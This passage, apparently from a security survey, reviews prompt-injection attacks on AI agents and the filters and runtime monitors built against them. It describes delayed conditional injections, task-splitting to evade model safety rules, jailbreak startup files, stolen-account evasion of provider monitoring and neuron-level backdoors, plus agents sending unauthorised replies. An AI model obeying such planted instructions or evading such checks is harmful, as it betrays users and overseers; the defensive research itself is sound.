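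Forever sells monitoring for agents, and KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), a German trade report on the case, notes that the company's account also serves as advertising. Its broader figures should therefore be treated with caution, such as the claim that about half its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers have already bought agent monitoring and may use agents more than most companies do. The account of the central event is more credible, because the package was already publicly known as malicious and Forever admits what the investigators couldn't find out.

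This attack was also detectable. If the file had asked the agent to send a document to a plausible address, no list of bad packages would have flagged it. Published incidents come disproportionately from attacks that ended in something a security product already recognised, while quieter attacks go uncounted.

### When the attacker runs the agent

An attacker may also be the agent's own user. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that used its model Claude to break into organisations. The attackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Check Point found that other attackers also divide malicious requests into innocent-looking steps to get round a commercial model's safety rules.

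Both resemble the case that Glukhov and colleagues analysed, in which the attacker knows the plan and assembles the parts. Someone reading the instructions for one of the spies' tasks would have seen technical work that a legitimate security tester might request. They would have needed to see many tasks from the same account to recognise a break-in. The campaign is strong evidence that splitting an attack works on models in real use, but weaker evidence about outsiders who try to split an attack on somebody else's inbox assistant.

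Splitting an attack also leaves many traces. In intrusions that Check Point Research documented, AI systems issued thousands of commands over dozens of sessions with little human direction. In most of the cases in its report, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victims' defences, revealed that AI was involved. A victim may well have noticed the break-in, since a file is missing or copied whether a person or an AI typed the command, but only the provider had the prompts.

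Check Point reports that the attacker in a breach of several Mexican government agencies put hacking instructions into the file that Claude Code reads at startup, and that every later session followed them without the attacker having to get round the model's rules again. Criminals now sell ready-made files for this purpose. The method resembles the Downloads case, except that the attacker owned the computer and wanted the agent to obey.

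The complete text was available to inspect at the start of each of those sessions, but the only person at the keyboard had no interest in inspecting it. The provider was in a better position to do so, because a commercial model receives the standing instructions with each request. A provider could scan for known jailbreak files as antivirus companies scan for known malware, but it would have the same difficulty as those companies when sellers rewrote the files.

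The provider can also look for unusual account activity, such as a customer who has only ever edited spreadsheets suddenly probing networks. Attackers can partly evade this check by using other people's accounts, which makes their activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. Check Point describes one campaign that collected AI login details from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had left exposed online, and a market where criminals buy access to such accounts. A sharp change in a customer's behaviour may still stand out, but an attacker who buys a programmer's account and uses it for programming will be much harder to detect.

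Attackers could avoid the provider by running an open model on their own computers. Check Point found that criminals often discuss this but that most who tried it went back to commercial services, because the models they ran themselves made more mistakes and needed expensive hardware. Providers can therefore still observe much of the attackers' activity, though that could change as open models improve.

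## Experiments on filters that read incoming text

Published incidents include only attacks that someone noticed, but researchers who plant attacks in an experiment can count the ones a filter misses. In recent experiments, ingestion filters, which check each email, web page or tool result as it arrives, have ranged from detecting almost all attacks to doing no better than guessing.

### Instructions that wait

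In a September 2026 study, Szczepaniak and colleagues tested whether agents are more likely to obey a planted instruction if it asks for the harmful act later rather than immediately. They used 896 pairs of attacks. Both attacks in a pair had the same harmful goal, such as forwarding the victim's mail, and appeared in the same document. One told the agent to act immediately, and the other told it to wait until a later user message met some condition.

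In each attack, the user first gave the agent a harmless task that required reading the document, then sent a second harmless message that met the condition. The agents had working tools in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office accounts. An attack succeeded only if the agent made the tool call that the goal required and the call went through.

| Model | Immediate instruction carried out | Delayed instruction carried out |
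|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 2.4% | 16.5% |

The delayed version succeeded more often on every model. The immediate attacks included the same second message, and no model carried one out at that point, so the difference doesn't come from giving the agent another chance to obey. About 99% of the delayed attacks that worked on Grok had no effect until the second message. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, often ignored the condition and acted straight away, so fewer than half of the delayed version's successes on it were properly delayed.

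Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that delay matters most for the more capable models that otherwise resist injection. Grok fits this pattern, but the two Qwen models refused the immediate instructions just as reliably and rarely obeyed the delayed ones. A safer conclusion is that a model's record against immediate instructions doesn't predict how it handles delayed ones. The average of 16.5% is a poor estimate for current agents, since four of the seven models date from 2024.

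The same study tested nine commercial agents, most of them coding assistants, with 30 attacks of each kind. Delayed instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, and immediate ones in at most 3%. A measured rate of 43% is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 61% because there were so few trials. More than half of the agents ran on models built for speed or low cost. Szczepaniak and colleagues add that a better immediate attack might have narrowed the gap.

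Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in outside data. It carried out none of the immediate attacks but 11.8% of the delayed ones, always after the second message. They attribute this to the planted text having by then become part of the conversation history, which the model treats as more trustworthy than newly retrieved data. If they are right, the best time to catch such an instruction is when the document arrives.

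### Filters before and after retraining

Three existing filters did poorly at this. PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classify the text itself, while PIShield uses the internal state of a small language model that reads the text. Each filter scores the text and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Szczepaniak and colleagues aimed for thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless text.

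The researchers tested the filters on 1,870 documents with delayed instructions and 3,998 harmless ones. They also ran the filters on a log of everything an undefended Llama-3.3-70B agent had read while under attack. Delayed attacks on this agent succeeded 34.3% of the time. They then retrained the filters on examples of delayed instructions and repeated both tests.

| Filter | Caught in documents, as released | Attacks still succeeding, as released | Caught in documents, retrained | Attacks still succeeding, retrained |
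|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34.3% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 99.2% | 29.2% |

As released, the best of the three filters caught only about half of the delayed instructions in documents. Prompt Guard 2 caught 16.5% at its default threshold. Lowering Prompt Guard 2's threshold enough to catch all of them would also have flagged 46% of harmless documents. For the other two filters, that figure was over 90%.

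Retraining cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1% with PIGuard. The filters had done badly mainly because nobody had trained them on this kind of attack. This is encouraging for anyone who runs an ingestion filter, since collecting new examples, much as antivirus companies have long done, is much easier than inventing a new kind of defence.

As released, PIShield was the worst filter on documents but the best on the agent's log, which consists largely of structured data from tools. An operator who chose a filter by its accuracy on documents would have rejected the one that stopped the most attacks. After retraining, the order reversed, but Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained PIShield on text cut off at 256 tokens and then tested it on text of up to 4,096 tokens. The 29.2% is therefore due more to this mismatch than to any weakness in the design.

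The attack figures for the filters are calculated from the log. An attack counts as stopped if the filter would have flagged any text in that run. This is reasonable because an agent can't obey text that never reaches it, but it also counts an attack as stopped when the filter flags only harmless text in the run. It also doesn't measure how much useful work an agent would fail to finish when a filter blocks text it needs.

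The retrained filters were weaker than SecAlign against immediate instructions. Immediate attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% with PIGuard, but never with SecAlign. Further training on delayed instructions cut the success rate of delayed attacks against SecAlign to 9.6%, though that rate had started slightly lower than it had for the filters. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that stating a harmful act as a future condition gets it past a model's training, but also makes the sentence longer and more distinctive, which helps a filter detect it. They recommend using both defences.

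### A purpose-built detector and its limits

Szczepaniak and colleagues also built their own detector, DeFuse, which cut successful attacks to 3.0%. It divides a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each one, and assigns the document the highest score. It takes about a millisecond per document, compared with 31 to 139 milliseconds for the other filters, so an agent could run it on everything it reads.

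DeFuse's 3.0% comes from a setting that flagged 5% of harmless text, while the retrained versions of Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard flagged about 1%. DeFuse had no setting near 1%, because it gave many harmless texts almost the maximum score. The nearest setting below 1% flagged 0.1% of harmless text but let 25.8% of attacks succeed. DeFuse is therefore the best of these filters only for an operator who can tolerate more false alarms.

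A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for an agent, because it applies to each piece of text the agent reads. If errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless texts in a run has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 18% at a rate of 1%. Since hostile text is rare, Axelsson's base-rate arithmetic implies that nearly all of the alarms would be false.

Long documents make this worse. If DeFuse wrongly flags a harmless window with probability p, and a document has N windows, the probability that it flags the document is

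1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 1% and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, that is about 98%. The formula assumes that windows produce errors independently, which isn't quite true of overlapping windows, but the measurements follow the same pattern:

| Length of harmless document | Share flagged at DeFuse's default threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 words | 6.4% |
| 100 words | 30.6% |
| 500 words | 85.6% |
| 2,000 words | 100% |

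A threshold chosen for emails can cause many more false alarms on other kinds of text. One threshold that flagged about 6% of harmless emails flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of government reports. When the researchers cut all the texts to 100 words, the rates were between 3.6% and 8.5%, so most of the difference came from length rather than subject matter.

Operators can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for longer documents. According to the formula, flagging only 5% of harmless 2,000-word documents requires a false alarm in no more than about 0.013% of windows. DeFuse distinguishes attacks from harmless text well enough to make this realistic. At 2,000 words, one threshold caught 96.8% of the attacks and flagged none of the 500 harmless documents, although the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results.

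DeFuse caught somewhat fewer delayed instructions when they were built from phrases not in its training data, detecting 88.0% at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. The harmful goals were still familiar, and Szczepaniak and colleagues say the gains from retraining all the filters were strictly limited to attacks like those in the training data. Their conversations also had only two user messages, so they don't know whether a planted instruction would survive a long session in which the agent summarises or drops earlier text.

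DeFuse detects the form of a conditional instruction, and its developers have not tested it against an attacker who knows this and rewords the condition. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated many published defences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to improve their attacks, while evaluations of defences still relied mostly on attacks from fixed templates. The success rates of 3.0% to 8.1% are therefore best treated as results against attackers who do not adapt to the filter.

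### When the answer is not in the text

DeFuse looks for a recognisable kind of sentence, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested filters on emails that need not contain one. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed only in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant had authority to act, for example by citing a company policy. In the other, it made an ordinary request or allowed for an automated reply. Neither version contained the stock phrases of prompt injection.

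Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 each scored all 8,400 emails, to test whether they gave higher scores to emails that asserted authority. The measure was AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen email that asserts authority scores higher than a randomly chosen email that doesn't. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

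Those scores alone don't establish that filters can't do the task, because nobody had trained either filter to recognise claims of authority. Szczepaniak and colleagues' experiment shows how much retraining can help, and a filter trained on these emails might well learn to spot the clause.

The filter still could not determine whether the assistant should reply, because that depends on what the user asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian paired every email with two user requests. In one, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In the other, the user asked the assistant to reply and confirm receipt, so it should have replied whichever clause the email contained. A filter that reads only the email gives the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This is a practical example of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument.

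They also measured how often two agents, an ordinary Llama model and SecAlign, sent a reply:

| User's request and email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only, ordinary clause | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only, claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply allowed, ordinary clause | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply allowed, claim of authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The correct rates are 0% in the first two rows and close to 100% in the last two. The claim of authority made little difference, adding about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign when the user wanted only a summary. Both agents failed mainly by sending replies the user had not authorised, even when an email claimed no authority. A perfect filter for false claims would have prevented very few of these replies.

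SecAlign did worse than the ordinary model, although its developers trained it to resist injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that it learned to ignore telltale patterns, or that its training assumed a simpler situation in which outside text should never lead to action.

The training also made SecAlign less useful as a filter. Neither model sent anything when given 4,300 human-written injections hidden in otherwise harmless emails. But when the researchers told the models to report suspicious content, Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. An agent that ignores an attack without reporting it protects that user for the moment, but leaves the operator unaware of the attack.

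Tests often miss such problems because they use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. An agent can complete these tasks while ignoring any instructions in what it reads. Wang and colleagues built a set of tasks in which agents have to rely on what they find, such as following a configuration file or choosing between two actions according to a result. None of the eight defences they tried was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Many defences had done well on earlier tests by suppressing outside text, and they failed on the new tasks. Filters that check text were efficient but did not protect robustly against sophisticated attacks.

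### Tasks split across several messages

A filter that reads several messages together may catch a split attack. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) tests this on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests. On GPT-4o, such tasks succeeded 87% of the time on average, because the model's refusals depended on the latest request.

The paper's monitor rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives, and judges where they are leading. A small model with carefully written instructions achieved a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than the reasoning model o3-mini, while reducing the cost by 90% and the delay by half. It also remained effective when the user mixed in unrelated requests.

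Splitting a task therefore works partly because the defence reads one message at a time, as Glukhov and colleagues' argument about permitted parts implies. A filter that reads enough of the sequence can recognise the whole task, and it doesn't need to be an especially powerful model.

Anthropic took a similar approach to replies in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). Its earlier system had one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies. Because a reply can look harmless without the question, the new system includes a classifier that judges the reply in the context of the whole conversation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get around the system. None found an attack that produced answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

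The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. A lightweight check screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the most compute-intensive classifier. This took one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the joint classifier on everything. Antivirus products save computation in the same way when they monitor only the programs that earlier checks could not classify.

The low refusal rate may be hard to match in a filter for prompt injection. Anthropic's classifiers screen for dangerous knowledge in a few fields that most users never ask about, but an inbox assistant reads requests to send, forward or pay for things all day.

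In both experiments the user was the attacker, and the filter could read everything the user had written. An outsider who spreads an instruction over several emails is in a weaker position, because the assistant may never open them together. The filter's task is also harder, because it would have to keep earlier emails and compare them with new ones, perhaps weeks later. The more text it compares, the more chances it has to flag harmless text by mistake, as DeFuse did with long documents.

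### Conditions hidden in the model

All of these filters work only if the attack is somewhere in the text. An attacker who can alter the model can store the harmful command in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and choose a piece of text to trigger it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper from November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues did this by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons (small computing units, of which one layer can contain more than 12,000). When the chosen text appeared anywhere in the agent's context, the model produced the attacker's command. A filter would have nothing to find, since the trigger can be as ordinary as a date.

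In one test of a small model, the trigger set off the command in at least 98.8% of sessions, and the command never appeared without it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports rates from 51% to 99.5% on two larger models, depending on the setup. These figures count how often the model produced the command; a complete attack would also need an agent with permission to run it. One altered model's score on a test of agent tasks fell only from 46.59% to 42.05%, so ordinary testing would probably not have exposed it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise describes altered models in general as behaving normally under almost all conditions.

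Examining the weights works better. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that needs no clean copy of the model for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the altered models in the test and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. That false-positive rate would be too high for an email filter, but a company may deploy only a handful of models a year, so it can investigate each alarm.

The check is more reliable with a clean copy of the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its supposed original before deployment and after each update. The comparison helps because this kind of tampering changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary retraining changes many slightly. It requires a trustworthy original, so it cannot help if the attacker altered the model before its first release.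 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, warns that no scan can prove a model safe.

Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique. It requires access to change the stored weights. An insider, someone using a stolen account or the publisher of a modified model might have that access, but the sender of an email does not. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned training data can also lead coding agents to run harmful code.

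### What a check at the start would have had to work with

The filters in the injection experiments received the hostile text as input. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' experiment, that text was in a document the agent opened during the task, and none of it appeared in the initial instructions. The drop from 34.3% to 7.5% is therefore good evidence for ingestion filters, but no evidence for start-time inspection.

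In the paired-email test, a check would have needed both the user's request and the email to decide whether a reply was appropriate. The filter was given the email without the request. A start-time inspector could have read the request, which is part of the initial instructions and shows what the user had authorised, but not the email.

The retrained filters could also inspect initial instructions when the delayed instruction is in a skill file, but their false-positive rates would probably be different there. DeFuse learned what harmless text looks like from office emails at the energy company Enron, and those emails rarely tell a machine to do something when a condition is met. Skill files do this constantly, because their purpose is to tell an agent what to do in particular circumstances. A filter for skill files would need legitimate conditional instructions among its harmless examples,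 and would have to distinguish them from malicious ones by the actions they specify.

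## Experiments on monitors that watch what an agent does

A filter has to recognise an attack from its text. A runtime monitor gets another chance when the agent acts on that text, much as antivirus products can catch a disguised program when it changes a file or contacts a server. Researchers have built monitors for agents around five signals, four of which have a counterpart in antivirus:

| Signal | Antivirus counterpart |
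|---|---|
| The order of tool calls | Sequences of system calls |
| The origin of the text that led to a call | The graph of which program downloaded which file |
| Writes to memory, configuration and skill files | Changes that survive a restart |
| Outbound requests and their destinations | Network monitoring |
| The match between an action and the user's task | None that is close |

A harmless run of the inbox assistant gives each signal something to work on. The user asks the assistant to find a printer's quote for a brochure, send Maria the total, and remember which printer the company is using. The assistant makes six tool calls:

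1. It searches the mailbox for the quote.
2. It opens the printer's message, which contains a link.
3. It fetches the quote from the linked page.
4. It looks up Maria's address in the contacts.
5. It saves a note with the printer's name to its memory.
6. It emails the total to Maria.

### The order of tool calls

Forrest and colleagues could learn which sequences of calls a mail program normally makes because its code was fixed. An agent is similarly predictable only if its job is narrow.

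Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, tested a monitor on two agents with narrow jobs. One matched patients' symptoms to hospital departments, and the other filed purchase requests for a car manufacturer. From records of normal runs, the monitor works out the order in which the agent uses its tools, and treats tools that appear in either order as interchangeable. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each short sequence occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The monitor flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

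For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the monitor detected 96.3% of the abnormal runs at the hospital and 93.3% at the manufacturer. The published precision and accuracy imply false-positive rates of about 3% and 7%, respectively. When the researchers removed the conditions from the hospital monitor, detection fell to 91.7% and the implied false-positive rate rose to about 10%, so the conditions of a sequence mattered as well as its order.

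Liu and colleagues also tried the monitor at a technology company, where it flagged 132 of 140 altered runs of an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. That agent always goes through the same five stages, so a run that swaps the last two is easy to spot. The inbox assistant has no fixed stages, and a monitor trained on its past runs might flag the brochure task only because few earlier tasks had involved a web page.

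Results on more varied work are less encouraging. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, including calendar, file and web-search work. A detector that received the order of the calls, the tool names, the length of each response and a numerical code for the arguments had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. With the content of the arguments and responses instead, its AUROC was 0.92. The best detector, a set of decision trees, pooled the content of all the calls and ignored their order. It had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 92.7% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7.1%.

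The order of tool calls was unlikely to help detection here, since most of the attacks changed a call's inputs or outputs without changing which tools the agent used. The content detectors may also have had an unfair advantage. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so a detector could partly have learned to recognise that model's style. On a second collection of shorter sessions, typically two or three calls long, the detector with the highest AUROC (0.784) wrongly flagged 21% of normal sessions.

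Small changes were the hardest to catch. One of the content detectors caught 36.8% of the 57 test cases in which an attack altered only the input to a tool, such as a file path. Changing the address in the assistant's email to Maria would be an attack of this kind.

Zavrak's detector also classifies a session only after it ends, which is useful for an investigation but too late to stop an email from being sent. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking an agent's steps during the run and halting it before the next step if something is wrong. It looks for the agent's own mistakes, such as endless loops and invalid parameters, so its results are not evidence about attacks. Checking the order of calls transfers well to agents with a fixed workflow, but there is little reason to rely on it for a general assistant.

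### The origin of the text behind a call

Kwon and colleagues' downloader graphs recorded which program fetched which file. The equivalent for an agent records where each value in a tool call came from. In the brochure run, Maria's address came from the contacts, but the printer's name in the saved note came from an outsider's email.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gets this information from the agent itself, through extra instructions that require it to name the source of every argument and state whether it copied, derived or made up the value. The monitor checks some of these reports against the text. For example, it records a mismatch if the agent attributes an account number to the user but the number appears verbatim in an email.

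Agent-Sentry then applies up to three checks to each call that would change something. First, a classifier uses 17 features, such as which tools the agent has already used and what share of the arguments came from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows calls below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above. For calls in between, it looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier harmless runs, and considers whether the values came from a trusted source. If the call is still unresolved, a language model compares it with the user's request.

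The researchers replayed 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, which handled work such as banking, travel and shopping. An injection had succeeded in 2,081 of the runs. The monitor blocked 96.8% of the attacks and let 96.4% of the harmless runs finish. At the base rate of 10 hostile runs in 100,000, it would interrupt about 3,600 harmless runs for every nine or ten hostile ones it stopped.

The monitor did much worse on tasks from two older test sets, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, when it had not trained on any runs of those tasks. It blocked 90.9% of attacks but let only 64.4% of harmless runs finish. A version that replaced the classifier with rules built from hand-written tests did better, at 95.0% and 79.1%. Sequeira and Iqbal attribute the drop partly to unfamiliar sequences of tools and partly to the wording of the older tasks. A user in those tasks may tell the agent to pay the bill described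 in a file without giving the account number or the amount, so every important detail comes from an untrusted source, as it would in an attack. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that real users would usually supply at least one of the details. Some would, but a large part of an assistant's appeal is that it saves people the effort of supplying them.

The paper's abstract reports that 94.3% of attacks were blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs were allowed. These figures come from the older tasks, using a version that the researchers tested on the same runs they had fitted it to. When they held some runs back for testing, the figures fell to 93.2% and 87.1%.

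The monitor blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three ways of wording the injections. This consistency is an advantage over text filters, which often fail on unfamiliar wording. The main weakness is that the monitor relies on reports of the sources from the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. The cross-checks reduce this reliance but do not remove it.

*AgentWatcher* passes the text and the proposed call through a small language model instead of relying on the agent's own account. It examines the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token in the text bears on each token of the call. It then gives a second model the three passages with the most weight, each about 210 tokens long, along with the user's task and written rules about what counts as an injection.

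On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this cut the success rate of attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 73% to 71%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell from almost half to 1%, and task completion fell from 62% to 58%. On WASP, a test for agents that browse the web, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 2% with no loss of completed tasks.

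Most of this result did not depend on tracing the origin of the call. When the researchers skipped that step and gave the second model all the retrieved text, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded just as rarely and the agent completed 70% of its tasks. Tracing helped more in some tests with long documents. In one set of programming tasks, it reduced the success rate of a simple attack from 10% to 3%. *AgentWatcher* is therefore better evidence for giving a capable model clear rules and the user's task than for tracing text to its source.

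Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so *AgentWatcher* recommends checking only before risky actions such as shell commands. If an operator counted saving a note and sending an email as risky, the brochure run would take about 16 seconds longer. Agent-Sentry's first two checks take less than a hundredth of a second per run. Its language model takes 1.2 seconds per call but was needed for only 3.1% of calls.

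The origin of a value is a more promising signal than the order of calls, because it can distinguish two calls that look the same. But treating everything from outside as suspicious would stop an assistant from doing its job. Agent-Sentry let harmless runs finish least often for the agents that worked with shopping sites (93.7%) and the code-hosting service GitHub (91.8%). These agents regularly take values from product listings and other people's bug reports.

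### Writes that outlast the session

*Gatekeeper* monitored the places where Windows programs register themselves to run again after a restart. An agent has similar places in its saved memory, configuration and skill files. Some of these should change often, since an assistant with a memory is supposed to write to it.

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a memory monitor among several defences. The monitor records the source of every entry and registers an anomaly when an existing entry changes or when too many writes come from outside the system. The rule about existing entries is poorly suited to the brochure run. If the memory already named last year's printer, replacing that name would count as an anomaly, but adding a new entry with a hostile instruction would not, unless it pushed the share of outside writes over the limit.

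The researchers tested the complete system with a fabricated conversation history in which the user appeared to have approved dangerous operations in advance. They used an agent that stores reusable skills in memory, and counted how often it behaved unsafely on the tasks where it got far enough to judge:

| DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode | No defences | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0% | 34.2% |
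| Fabricated history | 71.8% | 56.0% |
| Increase under attack, in percentage points | 20.8 | 21.8 |

SafeHarness made the agent safer overall, but the false history added as much unsafe behaviour with the defences as without them. With the model's reasoning mode on, the increase was 27 points without defences and 23 with them, a modest improvement. The test also began after the false history was in place, so it did not measure whether the monitor would catch an agent while it was saving a hostile note.

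Operating-system records of file activity can fill gaps in an agent's own log. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the operating system's core. The monitor first marks the agent's process. The mark passes to any process the agent starts, any ordinary file that a marked process writes, and any process that later reads such a file, even if the agent did not start it. Renaming the file does not remove the mark.

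In one controlled scenario, the monitor reconstructed a chain in which one process wrote a file and another read it later. The agent's application log had no record of the connection. Monitoring slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues tested what the monitor could record and did not measure how well it detects attacks.

A mark on a file means that the agent may have influenced it, not that a hostile email influenced the agent. A busy coding agent could mark most of a project in an afternoon, so an alarm for every marked file would be useless. But the record could be very useful after an incident, when an investigator needs to find everything a compromised agent wrote and every program that read it.

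SafeHarness also computes a cryptographic signature for each tool description at registration and checks the signature before each use. Any later change to the text makes the check fail, so no model has to judge whether the change looks hostile. A description that was already malicious at registration would still pass.

The same approach seems well suited to changes in an agent's configuration and skills, and the attack in the Downloads folder involved such a change. But neither SafeHarness nor Agent-Warden measures how reliably a monitor would catch these changes or how often legitimate setup work would trigger it. The signal probably carries over better to configuration than to memory, because an inbox assistant rarely has a reason to change its own permissions. These experiments did not test that judgement, which rests on the antivirus comparison.

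### Outbound requests and their destinations

BotHunter looked for infected computers by watching their traffic with the outside world. An agent's traffic is harder to interpret without knowing what the model was trying to do.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) present a monitor that uses eBPF to capture an agent's exchanges with its language model in unencrypted form, along with the programs it starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. The monitor links a reply from the model to a later action if the action comes from a process the agent started, follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or contains a file name or web address from the reply. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

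Zheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a coding agent told to build a software project. A file in the project led the agent to a web page with hidden text, and the agent then sent a system file to an outside server. The monitor condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. They tested only this one attack and give no detection or false-positive rate. The monitor slowed three ordinary programming jobs by 2.9% on average.

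They explain that the operating system's records are not enough alone, because an agent that writes a script to analyse data makes much the same system calls as one that writes malware. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for products that control agents, takes the same position. At that level, a monitor can detect a connection but not whether its purpose is to send an email or query a database, and it cannot read encrypted traffic without decrypting it. The specification therefore bars vendors from claiming compliance if their products monitor only the operating system. It is a design document and reports no test of this kind of monitoring.

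In the brochure run, a network monitor would record a visit to the printer's website and a connection to the company's mail provider. The mail connection would look the same if the email went to a thief instead of Maria. When an assistant works through online services, the destination that matters is usually in the arguments of the tool call, so the monitor has to check those arguments.

Agent-Sentry compares recipients and account numbers with its list of known values. It leaves web addresses off the list because they change too often, so this check would not cover the printer's link. Even a known recipient may not be safe. In one of Sequeira and Iqbal's examples, some users want to email a woman called Lily, while an injection in another task tells the agent to send her text from the attacker. The list can stop this attack only by leaving Lily out, which would also block the legitimate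 messages.

They compared Agent-Sentry with Progent, which enforces written rules about tool use. On the 5,380 runs, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of harmless runs finish. Cases like Lily's help explain the difference. Agent-Sentry can block the hostile email to Lily because her address came from a tool result and the user had not asked the agent to email anyone.

A list of destinations should work well when there are few legitimate destinations and they change slowly, as with payments to regular suppliers. It is much less useful for an assistant that answers mail from new people every day.

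### The match between an action and the user's task

Users usually tell an agent in writing what they want, which they rarely do with ordinary programs. This gives a monitor information that antivirus products never had. The monitor still cannot tell from the request alone what an action is for, which was Cohen's difficulty with viruses, but the request narrows the range of legitimate purposes.

The language model in Agent-Sentry's third check receives the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from any untrusted text that supplied a value. Sequeira and Iqbal also tested it without the other two checks:

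| Judge used alone | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-35B, tuned instructions | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-35B, untuned instructions | 75.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, untuned instructions | 81.6% | 70.5% |

With tuned instructions, the judge alone did about as well as the whole system, letting through slightly more attacks and blocking slightly fewer harmless runs. But its results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, so an operator who writes new ones for a different agent cannot assume the judge will match the best result.

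The judge also has to read some of the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it. Sequeira and Iqbal cite earlier work in which people manipulated such judges, and partly for this reason they use theirs only for calls that the other checks leave undecided. They also do this for speed, since judging every call would add 2.4 seconds to an average run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the full system.

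In tests by Wang and colleagues, defences that control tool calls used up to three times the baseline resources or refused so readily that the agent became unusable for complex tasks. In their survey, they distinguish defences that check whether a tool call serves the user's task from those that track information or enforce a policy. They found only two of the first kind among 41 papers on defences, although most of the others also depend on some notion of what the user intended.

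All six calls in the brochure run serve the user's request, but the user never mentioned a website or a contact list. A judge has to accept steps that the task needs even when the user did not spell them out. If the user had asked the assistant to deal with the morning's messages, the judge would have very little to compare an action with. Agent-Sentry's stated scope excludes some vague requests like this, such as an instruction to pay the bill when there are several bills.

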